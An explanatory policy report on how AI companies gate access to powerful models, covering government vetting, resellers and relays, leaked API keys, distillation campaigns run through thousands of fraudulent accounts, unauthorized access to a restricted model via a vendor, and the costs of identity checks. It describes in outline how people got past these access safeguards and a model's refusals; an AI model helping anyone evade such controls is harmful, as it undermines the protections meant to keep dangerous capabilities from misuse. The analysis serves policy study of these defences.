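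Using information that no AI company has, a government may be able to identify a company as a front for a foreign intelligence service, or confirm that a firm has permission to attack a bank's payment system. That would help screen out state-backed applicants whose documents are all in order. Anthropic doesn't say what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant, so it is hard to judge how much the collaboration adds. Access also still relies on promises, since applicants in this tier attest to their background checks and device security.

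The US administration had a larger role in June 2026, when OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. Specialized Access covers a narrow and plainly dangerous kind of work, but GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model, so the administration was in effect also helping to decide who could use a better tool for ordinary tasks. The restriction was temporary. By August OpenAI was describing the model's production safeguards, and it now lists the model as available for standard use.

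Government approval has a drawback for customers outside the United States. A foreign hospital may have as good a reason to test its systems as an American one, but the American government may know less about it and have less interest in helping it. A government may also favour applicants for reasons unrelated to safety. Published criteria would make both problems easier to detect.

### What ordinary users face

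Most people never apply to any of these programmes. They open an account, accept the terms and, for the best models, often pay. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that the subscription needed for Carbon started at $100 a month in the United States. In Google Search, the model was open to subscribers aged 18 or over in supported countries. The price probably excludes more children than a birth-date field does.

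For these users, the gate now mostly applies to individual requests rather than to the account. OpenAI lets ordinary customers use its main models but screens what they ask about cybersecurity. In an example OpenAI published in May, a user who asked for a working exploit received a warning and an invitation to apply for trusted access. Screening requests spares most people an identity check they don't need, but it requires the company to recognise dangerous requests, including ones disguised as harmless.

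Since July 2026, Anthropic has combined the two approaches by asking users for an identity document when it has flagged their accounts. Most users avoid the check, but anyone who misuses a model without triggering a flag remains as anonymous as before. An innocent user with an unusual job may also be flagged and have to provide identification. Because an identity document reveals little about a user's intentions, it mainly helps Anthropic enforce bans.

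The companies present all these checks as their own policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cite no law in their programme terms that requires them to identify users, whereas American banks must by law identify their customers. The checks are conditions of a contract, which the company can tighten or relax. OpenAI can change its biology terms by posting a new version online, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion. Both companies were able to strengthen their sign-in rules within months, and they could weaken them just as quickly if a competitor began to win customers by asking fewer questions.

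## Does limiting a model to developers or partners limit who uses it?

When an AI company approves a developer or business partner, other people may then use the model through the approved account. Such use, called onward access, may be intended, as when a developer builds an app for the public, or it may be theft that the account holder doesn't know about. In 2026 Anthropic reported that rival laboratories had used its models through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic offered another model only to selected partners, but a handful of outsiders began using it on the day Anthropic announced it.

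### One account, many users

Limiting a model to developers restricts who may build with it, but other people may still use it through the developers' products unless the developers must also restrict their own customers. Suppose a firm builds a homework app on an AI company's model and 50,000 schoolchildren use it. The AI company sees one customer, a professional developer who answered every sign-up question truthfully, and nobody asked the children any questions.

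Partner companies also choose their own users, who may include outside contractors. These contractors may work for several clients at once and may keep their access after the job that required it ends.

Programs usually reach a model with an API key, which works for whoever holds it. Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an older count of 46,000 leaked OpenAI keys a month. The count doesn't show how many of those keys still worked or how many strangers used them. But anyone who uses a leaked key has the same access as the approved customer, whatever checks that customer passed.

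Account holders can also resell access by running a relay, a service that accepts requests from its own customers and forwards them to AI companies. Some relays operate openly. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites one, OpenRouter, that reports 10 million users. The paper also examined five open-source programs for running a relay and found that none gave each customer a separate credential with the AI company by default. The AI company may therefore see thousands of people as one account. If one of them misuses the model, the company can refuse the request, but it can't ban that person without closing the relay's account, which would cut off everyone else.

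Even a careful relay operator would find it hard to keep customers apart. Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI separates stored data only between organisations, while Anthropic lets each organisation create at most 100 separate workspaces. A relay with thousands of customers therefore has to group many of them together. It could label each request with the customer who sent it, but the AI company would have to trust the labels.

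### Rival laboratories with thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid rivals to do it with Claude. Anthropic also refuses commercial access to customers in China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) describes how three Chinese laboratories broke both rules. They had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax had more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic did not say how long this had gone on.

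The total averages roughly 670 exchanges per account. A programmer who uses Claude every day could reach that number within weeks, so the average account would hardly have stood out. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

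The laboratories bought their access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic found that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through its routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened the checks on all three.

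Seven months later, Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including the original three. The table covers the five for which Anthropic gave totals.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one group, then a second group |
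| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one reseller's network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

These totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. Some exchanges may be counted twice because laboratories shared resellers, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting such exchanges. Even so, the tighter checks did not stop resellers from getting accounts.

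Alibaba's campaign shows how much a company can miss even when it is monitoring use of its model. The Reuters report *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September total covers some of the same weeks, so the two figures shouldn't be added, but it includes at least 122 million exchanges that the letter did not count. Either the campaign grew sharply after early June, or Anthropic later linked more traffic to Alibaba. Closing accounts evidently had little lasting effect, since Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second group of accounts when Anthropic banned the first.

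A simple limit on each account's use would have caught only some of this traffic. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. In one ten-day episode, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through its network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account made fewer than six requests a day, fewer than many ordinary customers make.

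Some of the people behind those requests did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. One of these customers, whom Anthropic considers probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of one person. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers, including someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. Neither customer had tried to get past a gate, though Anthropic would presumably have refused both if they had applied.

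A laboratory may not need an account. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from outside suppliers. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it, and Anthropic infers that it did so to collect such records. Resellers have also used keys stolen from legitimate companies, where stricter vetting would not have helped because the account holders were honest.

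### How common is resold access?

Anthropic is the main source for these campaigns. It competes with the laboratories it accuses, and it cites the February campaigns in support of export controls. It has explained its attributions only in outline, so outsiders can't check them. But independent researchers have measured parts of the resale market, so Anthropic is not the only source of evidence that a large one exists.

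In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for unofficial resellers in the published code of AI research. They started with papers from two leading conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used a language model through an API. Of these, 21 (about 23%) had used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched for the same resellers in other projects and found 17 services in 187 papers.

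The 23% is not an estimate for all users. Most of the researchers behind the 187 papers worked in places such as China, where AI companies restrict access, so resellers are probably more common in this group than among developers worldwide. But researchers who knew they were breaking the rules may have kept the reseller's address out of their published code. Most of these researchers were genuine developers and would have passed a gate that asked only about their occupation.

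The resellers were much harder to identify. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished the paper. AI companies' terms forbid customers to resell their keys, but those terms are hard to enforce against a seller who can't be identified and may be gone in a few months.

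Customers of these services don't always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 appeared to be a small open-weight model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Seven of the ten cheap relays, and two of the ten that charged at least the official price, gave measurably different answers from the official model. Changed settings could also explain a difference, and the sample was not random, so these results don't show how common substitution is. A reseller who substitutes a cheaper model gives nobody access to the real one, so counting resellers overstates how much access they provide.

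The other 11 relays showed no such difference, which suggests that many relays deliver the real model. For most of the sample, Wu and colleagues chose services that accepted a credit card or PayPal and required a deposit of at most $15. Some of these relays may have had permission to serve the public, but their customers needed little more than a way to pay, whatever checks the AI company had made on the relays themselves.

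Besides laboratories, the resellers serve students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China, at prices as much as 70 to 90% below the official ones, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Prices are this low partly because some resellers sell records of their customers' conversations to laboratories, and some secretly substitute cheaper models for the ones customers paid for.

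Uren argues that the market is so profitable that it would adapt to anything short of an outright ban. He may be too pessimistic, since a reseller who has to keep replacing accounts has higher costs and might eventually charge more. But discounts of 70% or more suggest that enforcement has not yet had much effect on price. Uren thinks the American export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they prevented almost everyone from using the models. The government lifted the controls at the end of June 2026.

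### A model for partners only

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and mentions around 40 other organisations. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since.

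The group reached the model through the computer systems of one of Anthropic's outside vendors, apparently with help from someone who worked for a contractor. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The weakness was therefore in vendor access, not in how Anthropic had chosen its launch partners. A vendor that helps a company run or test a model may also need access to it, and rules written for customers don't necessarily cover that vendor.

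Anthropic replied that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. This was reassuring about Anthropic's own computers, but the main danger of Mythos Preview was what someone could do with its answers. The group said it was motivated by curiosity, and it reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Its stated motive is another form of self-attestation, and there is little reason to trust it more than a ticked box. In September, Anthropic reported that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, but distillation is a different kind of misuse, so this doesn't settle what the April group did.

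The case came to light because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns by noticing patterns across thousands of accounts, but a few people asking occasional questions leave much less of a pattern. A group with criminal plans would have had good reason to keep quiet, and might have kept its access for longer.

David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Even if each person had only a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 7% among 75 people, the most that one organisation can have in Anthropic's Red Team tier. Among 3,000 people, or 40 organisations of that size, it would be about 95%. Limiting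 each organisation's users therefore does little to prevent a leak if Anthropic keeps approving more organisations.

Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access to the model. That is a guess, although an intelligence service would presumably try harder than a group of hobbyists.

### Two older cases

AI companies had good reason to expect this problem. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted the model files on an internet forum for anyone to download. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to bypass the approval process but said it would keep giving researchers access. That July, it released the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download.

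The LLaMA leak was harder to reverse than the Mythos Preview incident because the model itself leaked. As with Gemma, the developer could do nothing about copies already on other people's computers. One dishonest or careless recipient can permanently end the restriction on a downloadable model, however well the developer vetted everyone else.

The Cambridge Analytica affair, which involved personal data rather than an AI model, began with a developer whom Facebook had let onto its platform. Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge researcher, made a personality quiz that roughly 270,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time let such an app collect data about users' friends as well, and the company later estimated that this could have exposed the data of up to 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

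Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015. It removed the app and required Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to certify that they had deleted the data. Both provided the certifications. In March 2018 The New York Times reported that copies still existed and that its journalists had seen some of the data. At least some of the certifications had been false, and Facebook had again learned of the problem from the press. Facebook knew who had signed them, and the signers had agreed to its terms. This helped Facebook decide whom to blame but not determine whether they had deleted the data.

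### Rules for the customer's customers

An AI company can require developers by contract to restrict their own customers, for example by excluding children or banning the resale of access. An established firm will probably try to comply. But the AI company still relies on the firm to know its customers, and the developer of a homework app may know only the birth date each customer typed in.

Anthropic goes further in its Cyber Verification Program. By default, approved organisations may use the less restricted models only for work on their own systems. To serve customers, an organisation must get separate approval for each service or product, and Anthropic distinguishes three kinds.

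| Kind of offering | What the customer receives | Whether Anthropic allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the approved firm's staff have done with the model and reviewed | Yes, with approval |
| Constrained product | A defensive security product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers | Yes, with approval, but only with the lowest tier of access |
| Unconstrained product | Any other product, such as one that lets customers write their own requests to the model | Not yet |

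Limiting how much of the model a customer can reach controls onward access better than asking whether the customer is a developer. In a managed service, a professional decides what to ask the model and checks the answer before passing anything on. A dishonest client might still order a penetration test of somebody else's system, so the firm providing the service has to confirm that the client has permission.

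In a constrained product, software replaces the professional, and customers may find uses for it that its makers did not expect. This is probably one reason Anthropic limits such products to defensive work and insists on retaining data from them. An unconstrained product would make every customer of the approved firm a user of the restricted model, so anyone who vetted only the firm would know very little about who was using the model.

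Anthropic asks managed-service firms how the service works and who operates the model. A named company officer must approve each managed service or constrained product. Much of this information comes from the firm itself. A firm that served customers without approval could lose its access, but Anthropic would first have to notice. The methods that exposed the distillation campaigns might help detect this, since a firm that secretly resold access would probably send requests about many unrelated companies' systems.

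Under the programme, Anthropic also tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for itself. In the two higher tiers, an organisation may add only people who belong to the team named in its application. Security professionals who use Claude through another company's platform can link their account there to Anthropic and apply individually, which preserves the connection between person and account that an ordinary relay loses.

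Stolen keys are easier to deal with, because Anthropic can limit how long a key works. A thief who took one of the lowest tier's seven-day keys at a random moment could use it for three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026 that tier, like the higher ones, will accept no keys, and organisations' programs will have to sign in another way. But neither rule does much to stop an insider, who can use the next key or the new sign-in method.

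Anthropic can also require an identity check when an account shows signs of resale, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes resale more expensive but doesn't end it, since Uren reports that resellers get accounts past identity checks that use a live picture of the face.

A company can also restrict what a model gives people who already have access. Zhipu tried to copy the security skills of Claude Fable but, according to Anthropic, gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. The sign-up gate had failed, since Zhipu already had accounts, but Fable's refusals still protected the skills Zhipu wanted most, though they did not protect the other models.

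### What developer-only access does achieve

Limiting a model to developers reduces casual use, because most people who are merely curious about a new model won't open a billing account and write a program to try it. Non-developers were able to ask Gemma factual questions in Google AI Studio without doing either, because the site let them type questions directly. The obstacle is also getting smaller now that a chatbot can write the program, so it mainly discourages people who did not much want access.

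Limiting a model to vetted partners seems to do considerably more. All the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in September targeted models that anyone could sign up for, and it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Anthropic may have missed some attempts, and a laboratory may see little point in attacking a restricted model when a nearly comparable one is easier to reach. But vetting could plausibly make a difference, because a laboratory that wants millions of answers needs many accounts, while the April group needed only one way in. A reseller can't easily obtain thousands of accounts where somebody reviews each organisation.

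Approval also gives the AI company a party to hold responsible. It can question, suspend or sue an approved firm, and the firm has a reason to supervise its own staff. After the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic knew at once which vendor's environment to examine. With the resellers, it had to work out from the traffic who was behind the accounts, and even then could do little more than close them and ask the government for help. In its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic pointed out that American regulators can reach the company because it has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States. Uren doubts the US government will use that leverage, because it must also consider its wider trade relationship with China.

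## What do stronger checks cost, and who pays?

The largest measured drawback of a strong check is the loss of intended users who give up. In one experiment, 99% of American adults ticked a box to confirm their age, but only 18% finished a check that asked for an identity document and a live picture of the face. Fees are small by comparison, often a few pence per check. Strong checks also take users' time and reduce their privacy, and some people have no document that the provider will accept.

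### How many adults finish a check?

Lin, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, report the experiment in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*. They advertised a study of adult-rated romantic film clips. After people consented, the website told them that a company called AgeGuardian first had to check their age. The researchers had invented AgeGuardian, and they randomly assigned each of the 1,635 participants to one of seven versions of its check. The checks looked real, but no document or picture left the participant's device.

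| Check | Share of adults who finished it |
|---|---|
| Tick-box | 99% |
| Age estimate based on an e-mail address | 86% |
| Age estimate based on the face | 51% |
| Identity document | 23% |
| Identity document, with a promise to use the data only for the age check | 24% |
| Identity document, with a further promise to delete the data afterwards | 27% |
| Identity document and live face check | 18% |

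The promises made no statistically significant difference. *User (Non-)Compliance with Age Verification* (Cranor, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among people who saw a promise, about half of those who finished the check said it had made them more comfortable, while most of those who refused said it had changed nothing. The promises may mainly have comforted people who would have finished anyway. A better privacy policy would not have persuaded many people either, since only 0.86% of participants opened the one provided, according to law professor Eric Goldman's *More Data on Online Age Authentication Balk Rates*.

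The e-mail check was intrusive but easy. AgeGuardian told participants that it would look at records linked to their e-mail address, including their employer, mortgage and credit cards. Far more people accepted this than showed a driving licence. Participants were apparently more reluctant to hand over a document than to let a company look up their records, though the description of the check was vague and some may not have read it.

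Goldman had access to the full paper, whose findings are almost the same as the shorter report's. Every method except the tick-box and the e-mail check lost at least 48% of participants.

A real service could see higher rates than these. Participants had never heard of AgeGuardian, could not choose another method, and had little to gain from watching a film clip. The consent form also warned them that the researchers had misrepresented part of the study, which may have made some suspicious. But the rates could also be too high, because the simulated checks could not wrongly reject anyone, while a real check would lose some willing users to blurred photographs and mistaken age estimates.

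Results from other settings vary widely. *Measuring User Responses to Age Verification Architectures*, by Lin, Lieu and colleagues, found that up to 60.5% left when asked for an identity document in an earlier pilot with 99 people on a mock gambling site. Goldman's *How Often Do Consumers Balk at Doing Online Age Authentication?* reports that 12% of adults in a European pilot failed to complete age authentication. Pornhub said that more than 99% of users did not verify their age when asked. Pornhub has an interest in showing that age-verification laws drive users away, and Goldman opposes mandatory checks. But he argues convincingly that results vary because people persist when they need a service, expect to keep using it, and can't easily find a substitute.

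British adult sites are somewhere in between. Ofcom estimates that daily visitors to about 21,000 of them fell by roughly a third after age checks began. That drop doesn't measure the share of visitors who completed a check, because the total includes sites without checks, which gained some of the lost visitors. Part of the drop may also come from children who were stopped or adults who disguised their location.

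A security professional applying for a work tool has much more reason to finish than someone offered a film clip. The tool may save days of work, the employer may handle the application, and few other companies sell anything comparable. AI companies' professional programmes therefore probably have completion rates well above 23%. A chatbot open to the general public is more like the experiment, because many people try one out of mild interest and have several others to choose from. The AI companies do not include completion rates in their descriptions of their programmes.

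### What a check does to the mix of users

Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a model, and 1% of them are unintended users. A tick-box admits all 1,000 unintended users. It also admits 98,010 of the 99,000 intended users, at the measured completion rate of 99%. Now suppose the provider asks for an identity document, and a fifth of the unintended users get past it. That pass rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real one. The table shows the result at the experiment's completion rate and at 90%, which might be more realistic for professionals.

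| | Tick-box | Document check, 23% finish | Document check, 90% finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users admitted | 98,010 | 22,770 | 89,100 |
| Unintended users admitted | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Unintended share of those admitted | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Intended users lost for each unintended user kept out, compared with the tick-box | None | 94 | 11 |

In the middle column, the number of unintended users falls by four-fifths, but their share of those admitted barely changes because the number of intended users falls by almost as large a proportion. The share falls only if the pass rate for unintended users is lower than the completion rate for intended users. If 18% of intended users finished, as in the experiment's strictest check, and 20% of unintended users still passed, the share would rise to 1.1%.

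If each unintended user could cause serious harm, the number of them matters more than their share of all customers. Keeping out 800 criminals has some value even if the remaining customers are no more trustworthy on average. It is less clear that this justifies losing 75,240 legitimate users, particularly if some of them would have used the model to protect other people.

In the example, everyone also gets only one attempt. People who badly want access will try again, while those who gave up in annoyance may not. If each unintended user tried five times, with an independent 20% chance each time, 672 of them would get in and make up 2.9% of those admitted, nearly three times their share under the tick-box. Limiting repeated attempts is therefore nearly as important as making the check accurate, and it is much less trouble for honest users.

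### Fees, reviewers and delay

The automated part of a check is cheap. Among the British services that Ofcom examined, the median fee was about £0.06 per check, and most paid £0.10 or less. Matching a person to a photo ID sometimes cost a little over £0.30. For AI services, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimates that a one-off identity check costs less than $2 per user.

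Even at $2 each, checks on all 100,000 applicants in the example would cost $200,000. If each of the 75,240 lost users would have paid $20 a month, the provider would lose about $1.5 million a month, and the lost revenue would exceed the cost of the checks in four days. Most people who try a chatbot never pay for it, but even if only one in twenty of the lost users would have paid, the lost revenue would exceed that cost within three months.

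Building and running a system costs more than the individual checks. Most companies that bought a check from a supplier told Ofcom that setup cost tens of thousands of pounds. Some large companies with their own systems said these cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of pounds a year to run worldwide, though this was a small part of their revenue. A small firm can't spread the setup cost over as many customers. Several respondents told Ofcom that such costs had contributed to decisions to leave the market or block British users.

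A service that doesn't require an account may also have to check the same person on every visit. Most AI companies already have user accounts and can save the result of a check, so their checks should cost less over time than those of a free video site, even if each one is stricter.

Human review is much harder to expand. If each application takes half a day, one reviewer can handle about ten a week. Reviewing 650 organisations, roughly the number of partners in Google's Fairwind programme, would take one person 65 weeks, so a small team could manage it. Reviewing 100,000 individuals at the same pace would take one person about 190 years. A company that wants to serve the public therefore has to automate most of its checks, and automated checks mostly establish identity and age, not purpose.

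Human review makes applicants wait. Anthropic's two-week target for its Red Team tier is longer than the 13 days that Google held back Gemini 4 Carbon from general release. If a defender had to wait two weeks for early access to a model held back that briefly, approval would come after the general release.

Some defenders get no access at all. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, the US government's cybersecurity agency was not among them. Excluding a defender leaves vulnerabilities unrepaired, which harms the people who depend on the vulnerable systems. Those people may never have heard of the model, and they have no say in who gets it.

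### What users hand over

Many people object to identity checks before they have to go through one. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of Americans were uncomfortable giving a government ID to a social media company. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, the most common reasons for discomfort were distrust of the company and fear that the documents wouldn't be secure. Others disliked that somebody could connect their name with what they watched. That concern may well be stronger for chatbots, because people ask them about illnesses, debts and marriages.

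The fear of leaks is reasonable. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a customer service supplier. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, which the supplier had been using to review age appeals. Appeals are a weak point. A provider can estimate most users' ages from their faces and delete the pictures at once, but people who dispute the result send documents that someone has to keep until the appeal is decided.

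Storing data for less time limits the damage. One adult site told Ofcom that its supplier kept face images and documents for up to an hour. A social media company said it generally stored data for 72 hours and never longer than 30 days, and another said it had cut its storage of photographs from seven days to three. Users have no practical way to confirm these claims.

What users ask an AI model can be more sensitive than their documents. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study and stop attempts to get past the model's safeguards. The company acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this "carries real costs for us with customers". A law firm or hospital that has promised confidentiality may have to choose another model.

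### People who can't pass

Some people are willing to complete a check but can't. Rescorla and colleagues found that checks of government documents are accurate, but that many users, especially minors, don't have one. Credit cards can't fully replace these documents, because a significant number of adults don't have a card.

Face estimation needs no document, but it excludes other people. Liu and Scheffler (2026), in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, point out that people with some disabilities may be unable to align their face with the camera or hold still, and that facial paralysis or unusual features may make the estimate less reliable. They call for alternatives such as in-person checks, which would cost the provider far more than online scans.

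Most of the services Ofcom examined offered several methods, which helps most of these people. But each extra method gives unintended users another way in. If a provider accepts either a face scan or a credit card, a teenager only has to get past the weaker one. A provider can reduce this problem by reserving the alternatives for people who explain why they need them, though that creates more work for human reviewers.

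### The model that Anthropic switched off for everyone

Having no suitable check can also be expensive. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June, it received a government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees.

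According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order allowed to use them. Its other models remained available.

The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the danger and found, when it tested the examples in Amazon's report, that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could produce the same results. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers still bear part of the burden.

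On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, which had been without it for two weeks. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Some European politicians called this power a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

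In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would have to go beyond the usual identity check. A network address gives at best a location, which isn't enough because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. A driving licence usually doesn't show nationality, and many Americans don't have a passport. American export rules also generally treat permanent residents like citizens, although they carry foreign passports.

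Collecting every user's nationality in advance would have let some Americans keep access for less than three weeks. If ordinary users reacted like the participants in the Carnegie Mellon experiment, about three-quarters would have refused to provide a document. The records would also have made it easy to cut off foreign users. A company with many foreign customers may reasonably prefer not to build that system, although the next order might then shut out its American customers too.

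A narrower check makes more sense for organisations. An employer already knows which of its staff are foreign nationals and could restrict their access within hours if the AI company gave it the tools. That would have protected many business users, though it would have relied on the employer's word.

### Checking only people who ask sensitive questions

Most people never ask an AI model for anything dangerous, so a provider could check only the users whose requests call for it. In the system Wybitul describes, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a check for each one. While the model answered a question, software would determine whether the answer fell into a restricted category and whether the user had passed the check for that category. In biology, for example, basic facts would stay open to everyone, laboratory protocols might require an identity document,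 and riskier material might require a biosafety certificate. If the result was uncertain, the provider could log the exchange and review it rather than refuse to answer.

Wybitul's best argument is that if a provider asks for verification only on requests that models already refuse, no legitimate user is worse off, because they can accept the refusal as before or complete the check and get an answer. The effect on safety depends on the pass rate, because a criminal who passes the check also gets answers that the model would previously have refused. The check therefore has to be strict enough to justify making those answers available.

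Requiring a check for requests that models currently answer would inconvenience some honest users. To estimate how many, Wybitul searched the topic names in a dataset of one million Claude conversations for keywords such as "virus" and "genom". Matching topics accounted for 0.85% of requests, and biology topics of any kind accounted for 2.98%. Wybitul treats the 0.85% as an upper limit, because a well-designed system would restrict only some questions about pathogens.

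The estimate is too rough to be a firm upper limit. The keywords include "neuro" and "immune", which would match many harmless topics, but they would miss a question about a virus if it had been grouped under a topic such as homework help. The data also cover only the free and Pro versions of Claude, not business customers, who are more likely to include drug companies.

The share of users affected could also be much higher than the share of requests. If each request had an independent 0.85% chance of triggering the check, someone who made 100 requests would have a 57% chance of triggering it at least once. The real figure should be lower, because biologists presumably make most of the biology requests. But those biologists would face the check repeatedly, and they are also the people who benefit most from the model's knowledge of biology.

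More recent data is available for Claude Fable 5, which sends requests blocked by its safeguards to an older model. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that this happened in at most 5% of sessions. That upper bound is several times Wybitul's estimate, but the two figures measure different things, since a session can contain many requests and Fable's safeguards also cover cybersecurity. The Fable figure also predates the stricter classifier of late June. Even so, a check that affected one session in twenty would bother far fewer people than one that every user had to pass at sign-up.

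In the earlier example, suppose 5% of the 99,000 intended users eventually made a request that triggered a document check, and 23% of those completed it. About 3,800 would refuse and lose access to the sensitive answers, but could still use the model for everything else. When the check was at sign-up, more than 75,000 intended users lost access to the model entirely.

The drawback is that the provider learns a person's name just when they have asked a sensitive question. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse use without exposing individuals. An honest researcher may still hesitate to show a passport to get an answer about a dangerous virus. Providers could reduce this problem by letting people verify themselves before they ask anything.

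### Letting institutions vouch

A university already knows who its researchers are, so an AI company could ask the university instead of checking each one. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes this for AI tools that design proteins and other biological material. A researcher would apply through their institution, which would confirm their identity, role and intended use. The company running the tool would keep a list of trusted institutions, with stricter standards for more dangerous tools. It would also screen the tool's results and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose.

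This would move much of the work, and some of the blame, from the AI company to the institution. Feldman and colleagues argue that institutions are better placed to judge their researchers, and that researchers would hardly notice one more form among the approvals that laboratory work already requires. They also compare their plan to banking, where customers put up with identity checks and payments still go through. But banks and other businesses spend far more complying with anti-money-laundering rules than the authorities recover from criminals.

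They don't measure how much time institutions would need or how many researchers they would turn away. A large university with a biosafety committee could probably handle the work. A small college might have to create a new procedure for a handful of users, or decide that the tool wasn't worth the trouble. Independent researchers would need an institution to sponsor them and answer for their conduct, and institutions would have little to gain from taking that risk for a stranger.

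The main penalty would be loss of access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool could lose it for everyone there, and companies would share lists of the people and institutions they had excluded. Institutions would therefore have a strong reason to be careful, and might become too careful. A researcher wrongly placed on a shared list could also lose every major tool at once. Feldman and colleagues want a human to review any suspension but leave the appeals process to each company.

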